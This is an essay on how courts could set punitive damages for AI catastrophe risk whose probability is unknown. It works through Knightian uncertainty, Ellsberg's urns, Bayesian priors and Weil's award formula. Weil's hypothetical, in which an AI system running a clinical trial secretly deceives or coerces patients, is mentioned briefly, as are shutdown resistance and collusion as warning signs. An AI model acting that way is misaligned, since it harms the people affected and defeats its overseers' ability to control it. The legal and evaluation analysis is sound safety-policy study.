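# Legal decision rules for catastrophic risks whose probability is unknown

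## What Knightian uncertainty is and why an AI catastrophe award runs into it

Knightian uncertainty is a situation in which people can name the possible outcomes of a choice but cannot defend a probability for them. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Economists and lawyers also call it deep uncertainty or ambiguity. Courts and agencies face it whenever they have to act before the evidence is available. Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) to a journal issue on legal decisions under deep uncertainty gives American examples. The Environmental Protection Agency must limit arsenic in drinking water, although nobody knows how toxic arsenic is at low doses and a study large enough to find out is impractical. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure the safety of spent fuel whose half-lives reach hundreds of thousands of years, far longer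 than it can model.

Legal scholars and decision theorists disagree about what a decision-maker should do in this position. Some say it should estimate a probability anyway. Others say it should assume the worst, weigh the worst case against the best, take precautions without estimating a probability, or decline to put a number on the danger. The choice has large consequences when a court must set a sum of money. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed an award that would make the developer of an AI system pay for a catastrophe that the system risked but did not cause. The size of the award depends on the catastrophe's probability, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

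### Risk and uncertainty

Knight's distinction depends on whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probability judgments into three types. The chance of throwing a six is an a priori probability, which anyone can calculate because throws of a fair die differ only in factors that are truly indeterminate. The chance that a particular building will burn down is a statistical probability. An insurer can't calculate it from general principles but can count the fires among roughly similar buildings. Knight called the third type an estimate and reserved it for cases that fit into no class. His example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer calculates from whatever he can measure, but his situation is so nearly unique that nobody could tabulate enough similar cases to learn how often such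 judgments are wrong. Knight called what people can measure "risk" and what they cannot "uncertainty".

Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty less sharply than the modern term "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. No two buildings are quite alike, and hardly any business decision is wholly without precedent, so he treated the difference as one of degree. He also insisted that people facing uncertainty still form probability judgments and then judge how far to trust them. He wrote that someone facing a single isolated decision would act the same way whether or not the uncertainty was measurable. The manufacturer cannot check his figure, but he can accept that because he is risking his own money. A court, however, has to justify using such a figure to take money from one party and give it to another.

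In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) called the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain because he found no scientific basis for calculating their probabilities: "We simply do not know." In this sense, a roulette wheel is not uncertain at all, and the weather is only moderately so. He added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as though they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as holding that uncertainty is the general condition of knowledge and quantifiable risk the special case.

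How do people manage to act, if they do not know? Keynes listed three habits, and Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, finds a modern use for each. People treat the present as a guide to the future, and so conclude that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none. They trust that prices already reflect what is coming, as when they read the danger of climate change off flood insurance premiums. Or they go along with the majority, and consult the wisdom of crowds about the next pandemic. Keynes thought all three liable to collapse. (Sunstein dates the passage to 1921, the year of Knight's book, but Keynes published it in 1937.)

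### Bounded and pure uncertainty

Sunstein, who teaches law at Harvard, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases in which people know that a probability lies within some range, say between 10% and 20%, but know nothing about where in the range it lies. He calls uncertainty without such limits "pure" and treats the two as ends of a continuum. A range of 1.99% to 2% is close to ordinary risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty. He sets aside ignorance, in which people cannot even say what the bad outcomes would be.

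For an award of damages, the uncertainty about a catastrophe's probability should be measured by the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities in the range, because expected harm is probability multiplied by loss. If the probability is somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, the expected harm at the top of the range is ten thousand times that at the bottom. In his illustrations, Sunstein instead measures the range by the difference between its ends, which here is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the uncertainty about a rare catastrophe can look slight.

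Sometimes a decision-maker needs only bounds. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. An agency can adopt it without knowing the true figure, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This technique, called breakeven analysis, suits a yes-or-no decision when the answer is the same at both ends of the range. It helps a jury much less, because a jury must name a sum. Jurors might be satisfied that the developer owes something at every point in the range and still have no idea whether the amount is a million dollars or ten billion.

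### Ellsberg's urns

A well-known reply to Knight and Keynes is that the probabilities do exist and people's choices reveal them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure a belief by how far someone will act on it, so that a person who would accept a bet at two to one gives the event a probability of one third. The statistician Leonard Savage later set out axioms of rational choice and showed that an observer could work out a person's probabilities from any set of choices that obeyed them. If everyone's choices obeyed these axioms, most of Knight's unmeasurable uncertainties would be measurable. Sunstein quotes an objection from the social theorist Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could surely be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks whether anyone would act on that number.

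Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), offered a more exact objection. He described two urns, each holding 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn I may contain any number of red balls from 0 to 100. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each colour. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it is the winning colour. The people Ellsberg asked typically did not mind which colour they bet on within a single urn, but most preferred to draw from Urn II, whether the winning colour was red or black.

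Suppose an observer tries to infer the player's probabilities from these answers. The player would rather bet on red from Urn II, where red has a probability of one half, than on red from Urn I, so the player must think that red from Urn I has a probability below one half. The player would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I, so the player must think that black from Urn I has a probability below one half too. But a ball from Urn I is certain to be red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below one half. No assignment of probabilities fits these choices, so the observer has to conclude that the player was not acting on one.

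Economists use the term ambiguity aversion for preferring a known probability to an unknown one when the stakes are the same. Ellsberg did not think this preference was simply a mistake, because many people kept to their choices after he had explained the conflict with Savage's axioms. He reported that Savage himself was among them. The evidence that ordinary people reliably have this preference is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Weisbach reports a review by the economist Stefan Trautmann, who found that laboratories had reproduced the result many times, even with monkeys, but that it depended heavily on how the experimenter put the question. When the same subjects faced two versions of the experiment, only about 12% were consistently averse to ambiguity, and more than 60% behaved almost at random. The effect vanished in experiments designed to remove the fear of looking foolish.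 Subjects sometimes sought out ambiguity when the event was unlikely or when they stood to lose, and a small chance of catastrophe meets both conditions. Weisbach adds that citizens who dislike ambiguity might still want their officials to ignore it.

For a court, the fact that a thoughtful person can have this pattern matters much more than how common it is. If an expert witness's beliefs about a catastrophe resemble the player's beliefs about Urn I, she has no single probability for a lawyer to elicit, however skilful the questioning. She can honestly give only the ends of a range.

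### Punitive damages and their limits

Weil's proposal belongs to tort law, which covers lawsuits for wrongs other than breach of contract. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview from April 2024, he gives car accidents, medical malpractice and defective products as everyday examples. A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to leave her as well off as if the injury had never happened. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant or deter others. Weil explains that under current American law, a judge decides whether punitive damages are available, which requires malice or recklessness. The jury then sets the amount, and the judge may overturn its finding only if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

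The Due Process Clause also limits the amount of a punitive award. The U.S. Supreme Court tests the award against three guideposts: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil or criminal penalties the law provides for similar conduct. The comparison with harm is the one that threatens an award scaled to a catastrophe. In BMW of North America v. Gore (1996), a car buyer had won $2 million in punitive damages over BMW's policy of not disclosing repairs to new cars. The Court found the award excessive, partly because it was 500 times his actual loss, and remarked that nothing suggested the policy had threatened him or any other purchaser with additional potential harm.

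State Farm v. Campbell (2003) tightened the test. A policyholder had won $145 million in punitive damages against his insurer on $1 million of compensation, according to Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, and the Court reversed by six votes to three. The Federalist Society quotes the Court's statement that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" between punitive and compensatory damages will satisfy due process. Justice Kennedy's opinion suggested that the limit may be lower where compensation is already substantial, according to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision*. PastPaperHero's study summary, *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell*, says that in such cases a punitive award about equal to the compensation may be near the most that the Constitution allows.

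The ratios of punitive to compensatory damages are not quite fixed rules. The commentary *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)* describes them as guidelines that should leave room for a state's legitimate purposes, and complains that few courts ask why a state awards punitive damages before calculating the ratio. A state that used punitive damages to charge developers for uninsurable risk could give that as its reason.

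The phrase "potential harm" gives Weil a more promising opening. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp. et al* (1993), an oil and gas company had attacked another company's title to drilling rights in bad faith, knowing that the title was good. The actual damages were $19,000 and the punitive damages were $10 million, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The Court upheld the award, and the plurality compared it with the losses the scheme could have caused if it had succeeded, as well as with the $19,000. If a court may count harm that a defendant risked but did not cause, an award for a catastrophe that never happened may be possible.

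Weil's award would still go far beyond TXO. TXO's scheme had an identifiable target and a commercial value that the parties could argue about, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuries to nonparties. A court that counted potential harm in the ratio would also need to know how likely that harm had been. Otherwise, any defendant could face an award of any size because something terrible was conceivable.

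### Weil's award for uninsurable harm

Weil starts from the usual economic case for liability. An AI developer and its customers agree on a price that doesn't reflect the danger to everyone else. If the developer has to pay for whatever harm its system does to third parties, it has a reason to take as much care as the danger warrants. The argument fails where nobody could collect the money. After human extinction there would be no plaintiffs, and after a sufficiently disruptive disaster there would be no courts. Even in a smaller disaster, a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. Weil calls such losses practically non-compensable; a shorter name is "uninsurable harm". On AXRP he said that existing insurance policies seem to stop at around $10 billion, while his paper set the threshold for such losses at $1 trillion. He would have courts start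 with a low threshold and let a defendant raise it by showing that it can insure for more.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to "pull forward" the missing liability. When a system causes a limited, compensable harm of a kind that points to a greater danger, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the greater danger. He gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them without telling its human overseers, and some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries show that the developer misjudged the system's aims, and such a system might have done something far worse. If deploying it had carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe one-millionth of the monetary value assigned to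 that loss, divided among the injured patients.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for each patient's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the defendant's conduct.
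- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff would also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

CP/CT divides N among the plaintiffs in proportion to their losses. EP/EA then shifts money towards those whose injuries are most closely tied to the catastrophe. A patient the system deliberately deceived would receive a larger share than one who slipped on a wet floor in the same clinic, because measures that would have protected the deceived patient would also have made a disaster less likely.

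Weil uses CT in two senses. He defines it as expected harm, a quantity fixed before anything goes wrong, but says that to estimate it, the court need only find out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. The two readings can give very different awards. Take a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing one person a $20 million injury, and no other way of doing compensable harm. The expected harm is $2 million. If CT means expected harm, CP/CT is 10 and the injured person receives ten times N. Since the injury has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the developer's expected punitive bill is N. If CT means realised harm, CP/CT is 1, the award is N, and the expected bill is a tenth of N. Weil's stated goal, that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, fits expected harm. His instructions for the trial fit realised harm, and so does his clinical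 example, in which the awards add up to N. Using realised harm would also spare the jury from guessing at a further probability.

Whichever reading a court adopts, N is the hard term to estimate. It is the probability p of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss L, summed over all the possible catastrophes if there are several. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that poses two risks: the death of a million people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and human extinction, with a probability of 1 in 1 million. At the rough figure of $10 million a life that American regulators use, the million deaths add $1 billion to N. (Tort judgments value lives somewhat lower.) Extinction is a hundred times less likely, but it adds $80 billion, even if the court counts only the eight billion people now alive. The total therefore depends most on the probability of extinction, which is the least certain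 number in the calculation. If that probability were 1 in 10 million, extinction would add $8 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would add $800 billion.

Weil suggests that evaluators could estimate N one pathway at a time. For each way in which a system might cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and then the probability that a capable system would do it. The expected harm from that pathway is the product of these two probabilities and the loss. The sum over the pathways they identify is a lower bound on N, because they may have missed some. This method replaces one unknown probability with several narrower ones, which may or may not be easier to defend.

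Weil defines N as what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of the decision to train or deploy the system, given the information that the defendant had or should have had. The accident itself should therefore not raise N, and in the post he says that evaluators should not update their probabilities on it. He was a little more lenient on AXRP, where he said that a failure may show something about what the developer knew or should have known, though a jury should not read too much into it.

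Weil concedes that N may have no uniquely correct value. He expects rival experts to testify, and he would let the jury select any estimate "within the range of estimates that a reasonable person should have arrived at." Inaccurate estimates don't much trouble him, as long as juries don't err systematically in one direction. This is familiar practice in ordinary factual disputes, since juries already put figures on pain and suffering. Under bounded uncertainty, however, the instruction gives the jury no way to choose an estimate. If the evidence rules out everything below 1 in 10 million and everything above 1 in 1,000, but doesn't narrow the range further, a reasonable person could arrive at any figure in between.

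### From proposal to law

The award would depart from existing American law in more ways than its size. Weil's companion post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two shortcomings in the present rules, which are that a plaintiff has to prove negligence and that punitive damages are hard to get. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, because he considers training and deploying advanced AI an abnormally dangerous activity. He would also make punitive damages available even where no person acted with malice or recklessness. Without that change, the award would not apply to a careful developer who knowingly takes a small chance of an enormous loss.

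His paper discusses these as changes to legal doctrine. It separately lists the measures that would need legislation, including compulsory liability insurance, an AI safety fund financed by part of the punitive damages, and a credible announcement of the new rules before the first case arises. The announcement matters because an award that developers did not expect cannot have made them more careful.

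Weil was still arguing for the paper's approach two years later. A Harvard College (2026) notice for his talk on 27 February 2026 describes a framework of strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. It also says that he regularly consults with legislators.

### An invented case

A simple case with invented figures shows how much depends on the probability. An AI system injures a woman, and the court sets her compensatory damages at $20 million. The incident is a near-miss, meaning that it did limited harm but revealed that the system could have caused a catastrophe. Both sides agree that the catastrophe would have cost $10 trillion, which is above any of the insurability thresholds that Weil mentions. The experts agree that the probability of the catastrophe was between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000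 when the developer released the system, but none of them can defend a narrower range.

The plaintiff is the only person the system harmed, so on the realised reading CP equals CT and the first fraction is 1. With only one plaintiff, the average elasticity is hers, so the second fraction is also 1. The award S therefore equals N, which is the probability multiplied by $10 trillion.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Punitive award (N) | Ratio to compensatory damages |
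|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | 0.05 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 50 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 500 to 1 |

The lowest punitive award in the range is a twentieth of the plaintiff's compensation for her injury, and a large company would hardly notice it. The highest is 500 times her compensation, the same multiple the Supreme Court rejected in Gore, and equals the largest insurance policy Weil thinks a company could now buy.

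The constitutional limits would cut off the largest awards in this range if a court measured the award against actual harm alone. A limit of nine times the compensation would cap the award at $180 million, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 56,000, and a limit equal to the compensation would cap it at $20 million, or 1 in 500,000. Neither cap depends on how dangerous the system was. The table shows awards before any cap. They differ only because the probability does, and the evidence in the case supports every row equally well.

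## The case for putting a number on the risk anyway

A Bayesian assigns a probability to every uncertain belief and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Bayesians would give the jury in the invented case a way to settle on one award between $1 million and $10 billion. A juror who cannot narrow the range of probabilities should decide how much weight each one deserves, take the weighted average, and multiply it by the $10 trillion loss. Bayesians argue that anyone who declines to do this will eventually make choices that are hard to defend.

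### Savage's sure-thing principle

The argument starts from one of Savage's requirements for rational choice, the sure-thing principle. Weisbach retells Savage's example of a man who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. He should therefore buy it now, without knowing who will win. More generally, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to the choice between them.

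Ellsberg's subjects violate Savage's principle. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) illustrates this with an urn of 120 balls, 40 black and 80 red or yellow in unknown proportions. A player can win $10 by betting on black or on red. Ellsberg expected people to choose black, because its probability is known to be one third. Now suppose a yellow ball also pays $10, whichever colour the player bet on. Ellsberg expected people to switch to red, because the probability of drawing red or yellow is known to be two thirds. But a yellow ball pays the same under both bets, so under Savage's principle the change gives people no reason to switch.

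Some economists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Sunstein quotes Milton Friedman, who considered it invalid and held that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". He also quotes a textbook by Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley, who call the distinction sterile because nobody knows a true objective probability. In their view, a probability is only a degree of belief, and a juror can have one about an AI catastrophe as easily as about a coin toss.

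Friedman's claim is too strong as a description of how people behave. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey the research on ambiguity, point out that ambiguity aversion violates the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs. Sunstein objects that even where choices do imply probabilities, they don't show that the probabilities are any good. An observer could calculate probabilities from the way his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but the dogs still face uncertainty. The Bayesian case therefore has to rest on Savage's principle as advice about how to choose.

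### Why officials should not copy ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein defend the principle as advice. They call a decision irrational if the person who made it would regret it after having it explained to her, without learning any new facts. Many of Ellsberg's subjects did not regret their choices between urns when he explained them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these subjects would have regrets if they had to make several decisions in a row.

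A player who follows the rule called maxmin expected utility judges every bet by the least favourable mix of colours. She prefers betting on red or yellow, which is worth $6.67 on average whatever the mix, to betting on black or yellow, which might be worth only $3.33. Before she bets, someone offers to tell her, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between black and red. The probability of black is now at least one third, while the probability of red could be zero, so she will choose black. She can see in advance that accepting the information would leave her with the black-or-yellow bet, which she considers worse, so her rule implies that she should pay up to $3.33 not to be told.

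She could avoid this by resolving to bet on red whatever she hears, but then her choices depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she has to buy the prize for a yellow ball in advance. If it costs $3, she buys it, and she bets on red as planned when she learns that the ball is not yellow. If it costs $4, she doesn't buy it, and she bets on black when she learns that the ball is not yellow. In both cases her final choice is between the same two bets at the same odds, so the earlier purchase should not matter. She could also discard whichever probabilities would make her change her mind, but then her beliefs depend on her plans as well as on the evidence.

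Weisbach traces these difficulties to the fact that ambiguity-averse people have to give up Bayes's rule. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Without the rule, he writes, it is difficult to analyse even the chance of snow in Chicago given that it is winter.

Al-Najjar's *A Bayesian Framework for the Precautionary Principle* (2015) concludes that public officials need a Bayesian process to make policy rationally, since otherwise they may recommend policies that depend on sunk costs or suppress free information. In Weisbach's summary of the argument, people who hire agents to act for them should not want those agents to repeat their mistakes. A court that preferred not to see a free safety test of the AI system, for example, would be hard to defend.

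Weisbach also reports an argument by Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser that agencies should sometimes seek out unknown risks. Suppose a patient needs two doses of a drug. An established drug works half the time, and a new one has an unknown success rate. The patient can try the new drug, take it again if it works, and switch if it fails. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, this plan averages 1.08 successes, compared with 1 for two doses of the established drug. The benefit depends on the patient surviving the first failure, so the argument applies to limited harms, such as near-misses, but not to catastrophes.

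Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's results makes their case weaker in court than in the laboratory. In ordinary life, they say, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged it, so people learn to be wary and remain so even in experiments where nothing is rigged. They accept that ambiguity aversion is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds. In a lawsuit, each side chooses its own experts, and the developer may have run many of the tests those experts rely on. A juror who distrusts an unknown probability may therefore be responding sensibly to the people presenting it. Their criticism also leaves out minimax regret, one of the alternatives to Bayesian choice.

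### Weil's defence of estimation

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from the practice of regulation. He admits that estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but says that any programme to reduce AI risk faces it, whether it works through regulation, subsidies or philanthropy. Deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost implies an estimate of the risk. A regulator must also estimate, before the system has failed, what compliance will cost and how much each rule will reduce the danger.

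Weil uses his clinical-trial example to show the kind of calculation he expects from a court. Each of 100 patients suffers $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages, or 200 times her compensation. Weil assumes the 0.2% figure. If the court could say only that the probability lay between 0.002% and 2%, total punitive damages would lie between $20 million and $20 billion.

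Regulation usually implies a much less exact estimate of the risk than a damages award needs. If an agency requires a $1 billion safeguard that would eliminate the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, its decision implies only that the probability is at least 1 in 10,000. The agency would make the same decision whether the probability was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 1,000, but a jury applying Weil's formula would award $2 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second. Courts are therefore no worse than regulators at judging whether the risk justifies a given precaution, but they have a harder task when they must turn the risk into a sum of money.

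Weil replies that the jury decides later and knows more, because a particular system has failed in a particular way. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that the award should reflect what a reasonable person would have estimated before the failure. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he points out that an accident makes it more likely that the system was misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from those its developers intended. It also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. He would exclude both effects from the estimate and let evaluators use the accident only to choose which dangers to study, which leaves the jury with a smaller advantage than he claims.

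### Building the estimate from model evaluations

Weil would base the estimate on model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. He mentions METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that carry out such tests. For each route to catastrophe, he would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the system could follow it, and another to estimate the probability that it would do so if it could.

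Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators study whether a system could help to release an engineered virus. They put the probability that it has the necessary skill between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. It is harder to test whether the system would use that skill, because it may behave differently outside the laboratory, so they can only put that probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Multiplying the two lower figures and then the two upper figures gives a combined range of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. Splitting the question has not narrowed this range, but it has shown that most of the uncertainty concerns the system's behaviour, so evaluators know which tests would narrow the range most.

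Weil treats the sum over all the routes as a lower bound, but that holds only if the estimates for the routes evaluators studied are not too high. If a panel guesses 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1 million, the sum may be far above the real risk even if the panel has missed several routes. Weil also wants evaluators to consider broader warning signs, such as power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, or willingness to collude with other systems. These are reasons to raise an estimate, but someone still has to judge by how much.

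*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) recommends catastrophe bonds for AI risks too extreme for ordinary insurance. Investors in these bonds lose money if a specified disaster occurs, so the return they demand gives some indication of how likely they think it is. They may also demand a higher return because they dislike ambiguity, which would make the disaster look more likely than they think it is. Bond prices would indicate little about the probability of human extinction, because nobody would survive to settle the bonds.

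### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits can still use break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefits would have to be to cover the cost. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sunstein, 2015) gives the example of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2012 rule against prison rape, which cost about $500 million a year. The department did not predict how many rapes the rule would prevent. It valued preventing one rape at $310,000 or more, depending on the method, and calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs if the rule prevented 1,671 of the roughly 260,000 rapes that occurred each year. This is less than 1%, so the department could defend the rule without a forecast.

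Sunstein's financial example is closer to an AI catastrophe. A rule costing up to $2 billion is meant to prevent a financial meltdown that would cost at least $150 billion. To pay for itself, the rule has to reduce the probability of a meltdown by 1 in 75. (Sunstein first suggests that one percentage point would be enough, but that would save only an expected $1.5 billion.) He concedes that a reduction of 1 in 75 may look high and speculative for a single rule. If a meltdown would cost $3 trillion, which some analysts think possible, the rule needs a reduction of only 1 in 1,500. The required reduction therefore depends on the cost of a meltdown, which is also disputed. Sunstein accepts that for some regulations no form of break-even analysis may be possible.

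In the invented case, a court could use break-even analysis to judge whether the developer should have taken a particular precaution. Suppose a safeguard would have eliminated the risk of catastrophe. If it cost $500,000, it was worth buying even at the lowest probability in the range, which gives an expected loss of $1 million. If it cost $20 billion, it was not worth buying even at the highest probability, which gives an expected loss of $10 billion. For any cost between $1 million and $10 billion, the method gives no answer. An answer would help the court decide whether the developer was negligent, which it would not need to know under Weil's strict liability.

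### Bayesian model averaging

Experts often disagree because they use different models. In another method, Bayesian model averaging, an analyst gives each model a probability of being correct and averages the models' results, weighted by those probabilities. Weisbach reports that the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf recommend this method when analysts have informed views about which models are likely to be right.

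Suppose one model of the AI system implies a 1 in 10 million probability of catastrophe and another implies 1 in 1,000. A jury that finds the two equally credible would award about $5 billion. If it gave the second model a 10% chance of being right, the award would be about $1 billion, and at 1%, about $100 million. The first model adds almost nothing to any of these totals, so the award is roughly $10 billion multiplied by the jury's confidence in the second model. The jury has therefore replaced the unknown probability of catastrophe with the unknown probability that the second model is right.

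Analysts can often find the weights by checking how well each model predicted past events, but they cannot do this directly for a catastrophe that has never happened. Brock and Durlauf think model averaging is unhelpful when the analyst has only uninformed beliefs about the models. They would instead show the decision-maker a plot of every model's results and let him choose a rule. Weisbach also describes a comparison in which leading energy models used the same data to calculate the carbon price needed for a given cut in American emissions. Their answers differed by a factor of five, and he concludes that they were effectively uninformative. The spread is wider in the invented case, where the highest probability is ten thousand times the lowest.

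### Three figures from one range

If the experts cannot supply weights, the jury might choose a prior, meaning the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence in question. Here the prior would assign a probability to each possible value of p, the probability of catastrophe, which ranges from a (1 in 10 million) to b (1 in 1,000).

One choice is a uniform prior, which treats equal intervals of p as equally likely. Its average is halfway between the ends:

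(a + b) / 2 = (0.0000001 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.00050005

Multiplied by $10 trillion, this gives an award of about $5.0 billion.

A log-uniform prior instead treats equal ratios as equally likely, so that p has the same chance of lying between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Its average is:

(b − a) / ln(b / a) = 0.0009999 / 9.2103 = 0.00010856

This gives about $1.09 billion. A jury might also take the geometric midpoint, which is as many times greater than a as it is smaller than b:

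√(a × b) = 0.00001

This is 1 in 100,000, and the award is $100 million.

| Method | Probability used | Punitive award | Ratio to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 in 2,000 | $5.0 billion | 250 to 1 |
| Log-uniform prior | about 1 in 9,200 | $1.09 billion | 54 to 1 |
| Geometric midpoint | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 5 to 1 |

The largest of these awards is fifty times the smallest, although all three come from the same evidence. A Bayesian can fairly object to using the geometric midpoint, because it is the median of the log-uniform prior and expected harm depends on the mean. The other two awards still differ by a factor of about 4.6, and no Bayesian rule requires the jury to use either of the priors behind them. A prior concentrated near one end of the range would be just as coherent, and could produce an award close to $1 million or to $10 billion.

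The usual argument for a uniform prior is the principle of insufficient reason, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour one over another. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because people then have no reason to think the possibilities equally likely either. The result also depends on how people describe the range. Suppose the jury instead considers the average number of releases of such a system per catastrophe, which lies between 1,000 and 10 million. If it treats every number in that interval as equally likely, the average probability falls to about 1 in 1.1 million and the award to $9.2 million.

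Bayesians can reply that a prior should express what people know, and that experts are rarely as ignorant as the principle assumes. The uniform prior, for example, puts a 90% chance on p being above 1 in 10,000. An expert who finds that too pessimistic has some information and should adjust the prior to reflect it. Sunstein himself thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that agencies can sometimes assign probabilities to probabilities. This reply is useful for questioning an expert witness, because it makes her state an assumption that the other side can attack. It doesn't help in the invented case, where none of the experts can defend any way of dividing up the range.

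Savage's axioms require each person's choices to be consistent, but two people can satisfy them with very different probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, acknowledge that Bayesian methodology does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. The argument from the sure-thing principle therefore supports the claim that each juror should have a single probability. But a court needs a probability it can justify to a defendant whose own coherent prior would reduce the award to one-fiftieth, and coherence alone cannot justify choosing the court's probability over the defendant's.

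### Norway and fat tails

Elster asks whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and Sunstein quotes his conclusion that even if it is always possible to elicit a probability, it doesn't follow that one ought to act on it. A Bayesian would answer that refusing to act on a number is also an action. A fund choosing today between a gift to Norway's democracy in 3000 and a gift to something else would show by its choice roughly how likely it thought that democracy was to last. Similarly, a jury that awards no punitive damages leaves the developer in the same position as if the risk had been zero.

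This answer is right about consequences, but a court that awards nothing does not necessarily believe the risk was zero. Courts ordinarily rule against a party that fails to meet its burden of proof, whatever they privately think is true. Elster's objection is therefore stronger in a courtroom than in an investment office, where nobody has to prove anything before acting.

In his 2009 work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman identified a different problem. The expected loss from a danger has no upper limit if the harm grows faster than its probability falls. This can happen when the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that people who learn about a danger from limited data should often expect a fat tail, because they are also unsure how widely the outcomes vary.

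Suppose that a $10 trillion catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1 million, and that each tenfold increase in the loss makes it half as likely. The first catastrophe adds $10 million to the expected loss. One costing $100 trillion adds $50 million, one costing $1,000 trillion adds $250 million, and each larger one adds five times as much as the one before. The total grows without limit unless someone caps the loss. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A court that capped the loss there would count the first four catastrophes, up to $10,000 trillion, and reach an expected loss of $1.56 billion. If it also valued future generations and so counted the fifth, at $100,000 trillion, it would add $6.25 billion.

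The invented case avoids this problem because both sides agree on a loss of $10 trillion. In a real case, a court could avoid an infinite award by setting a maximum loss, but if the distribution of losses has a fat tail, that maximum would largely determine the award. The court could not work out where to set it from the evidence about the AI system.

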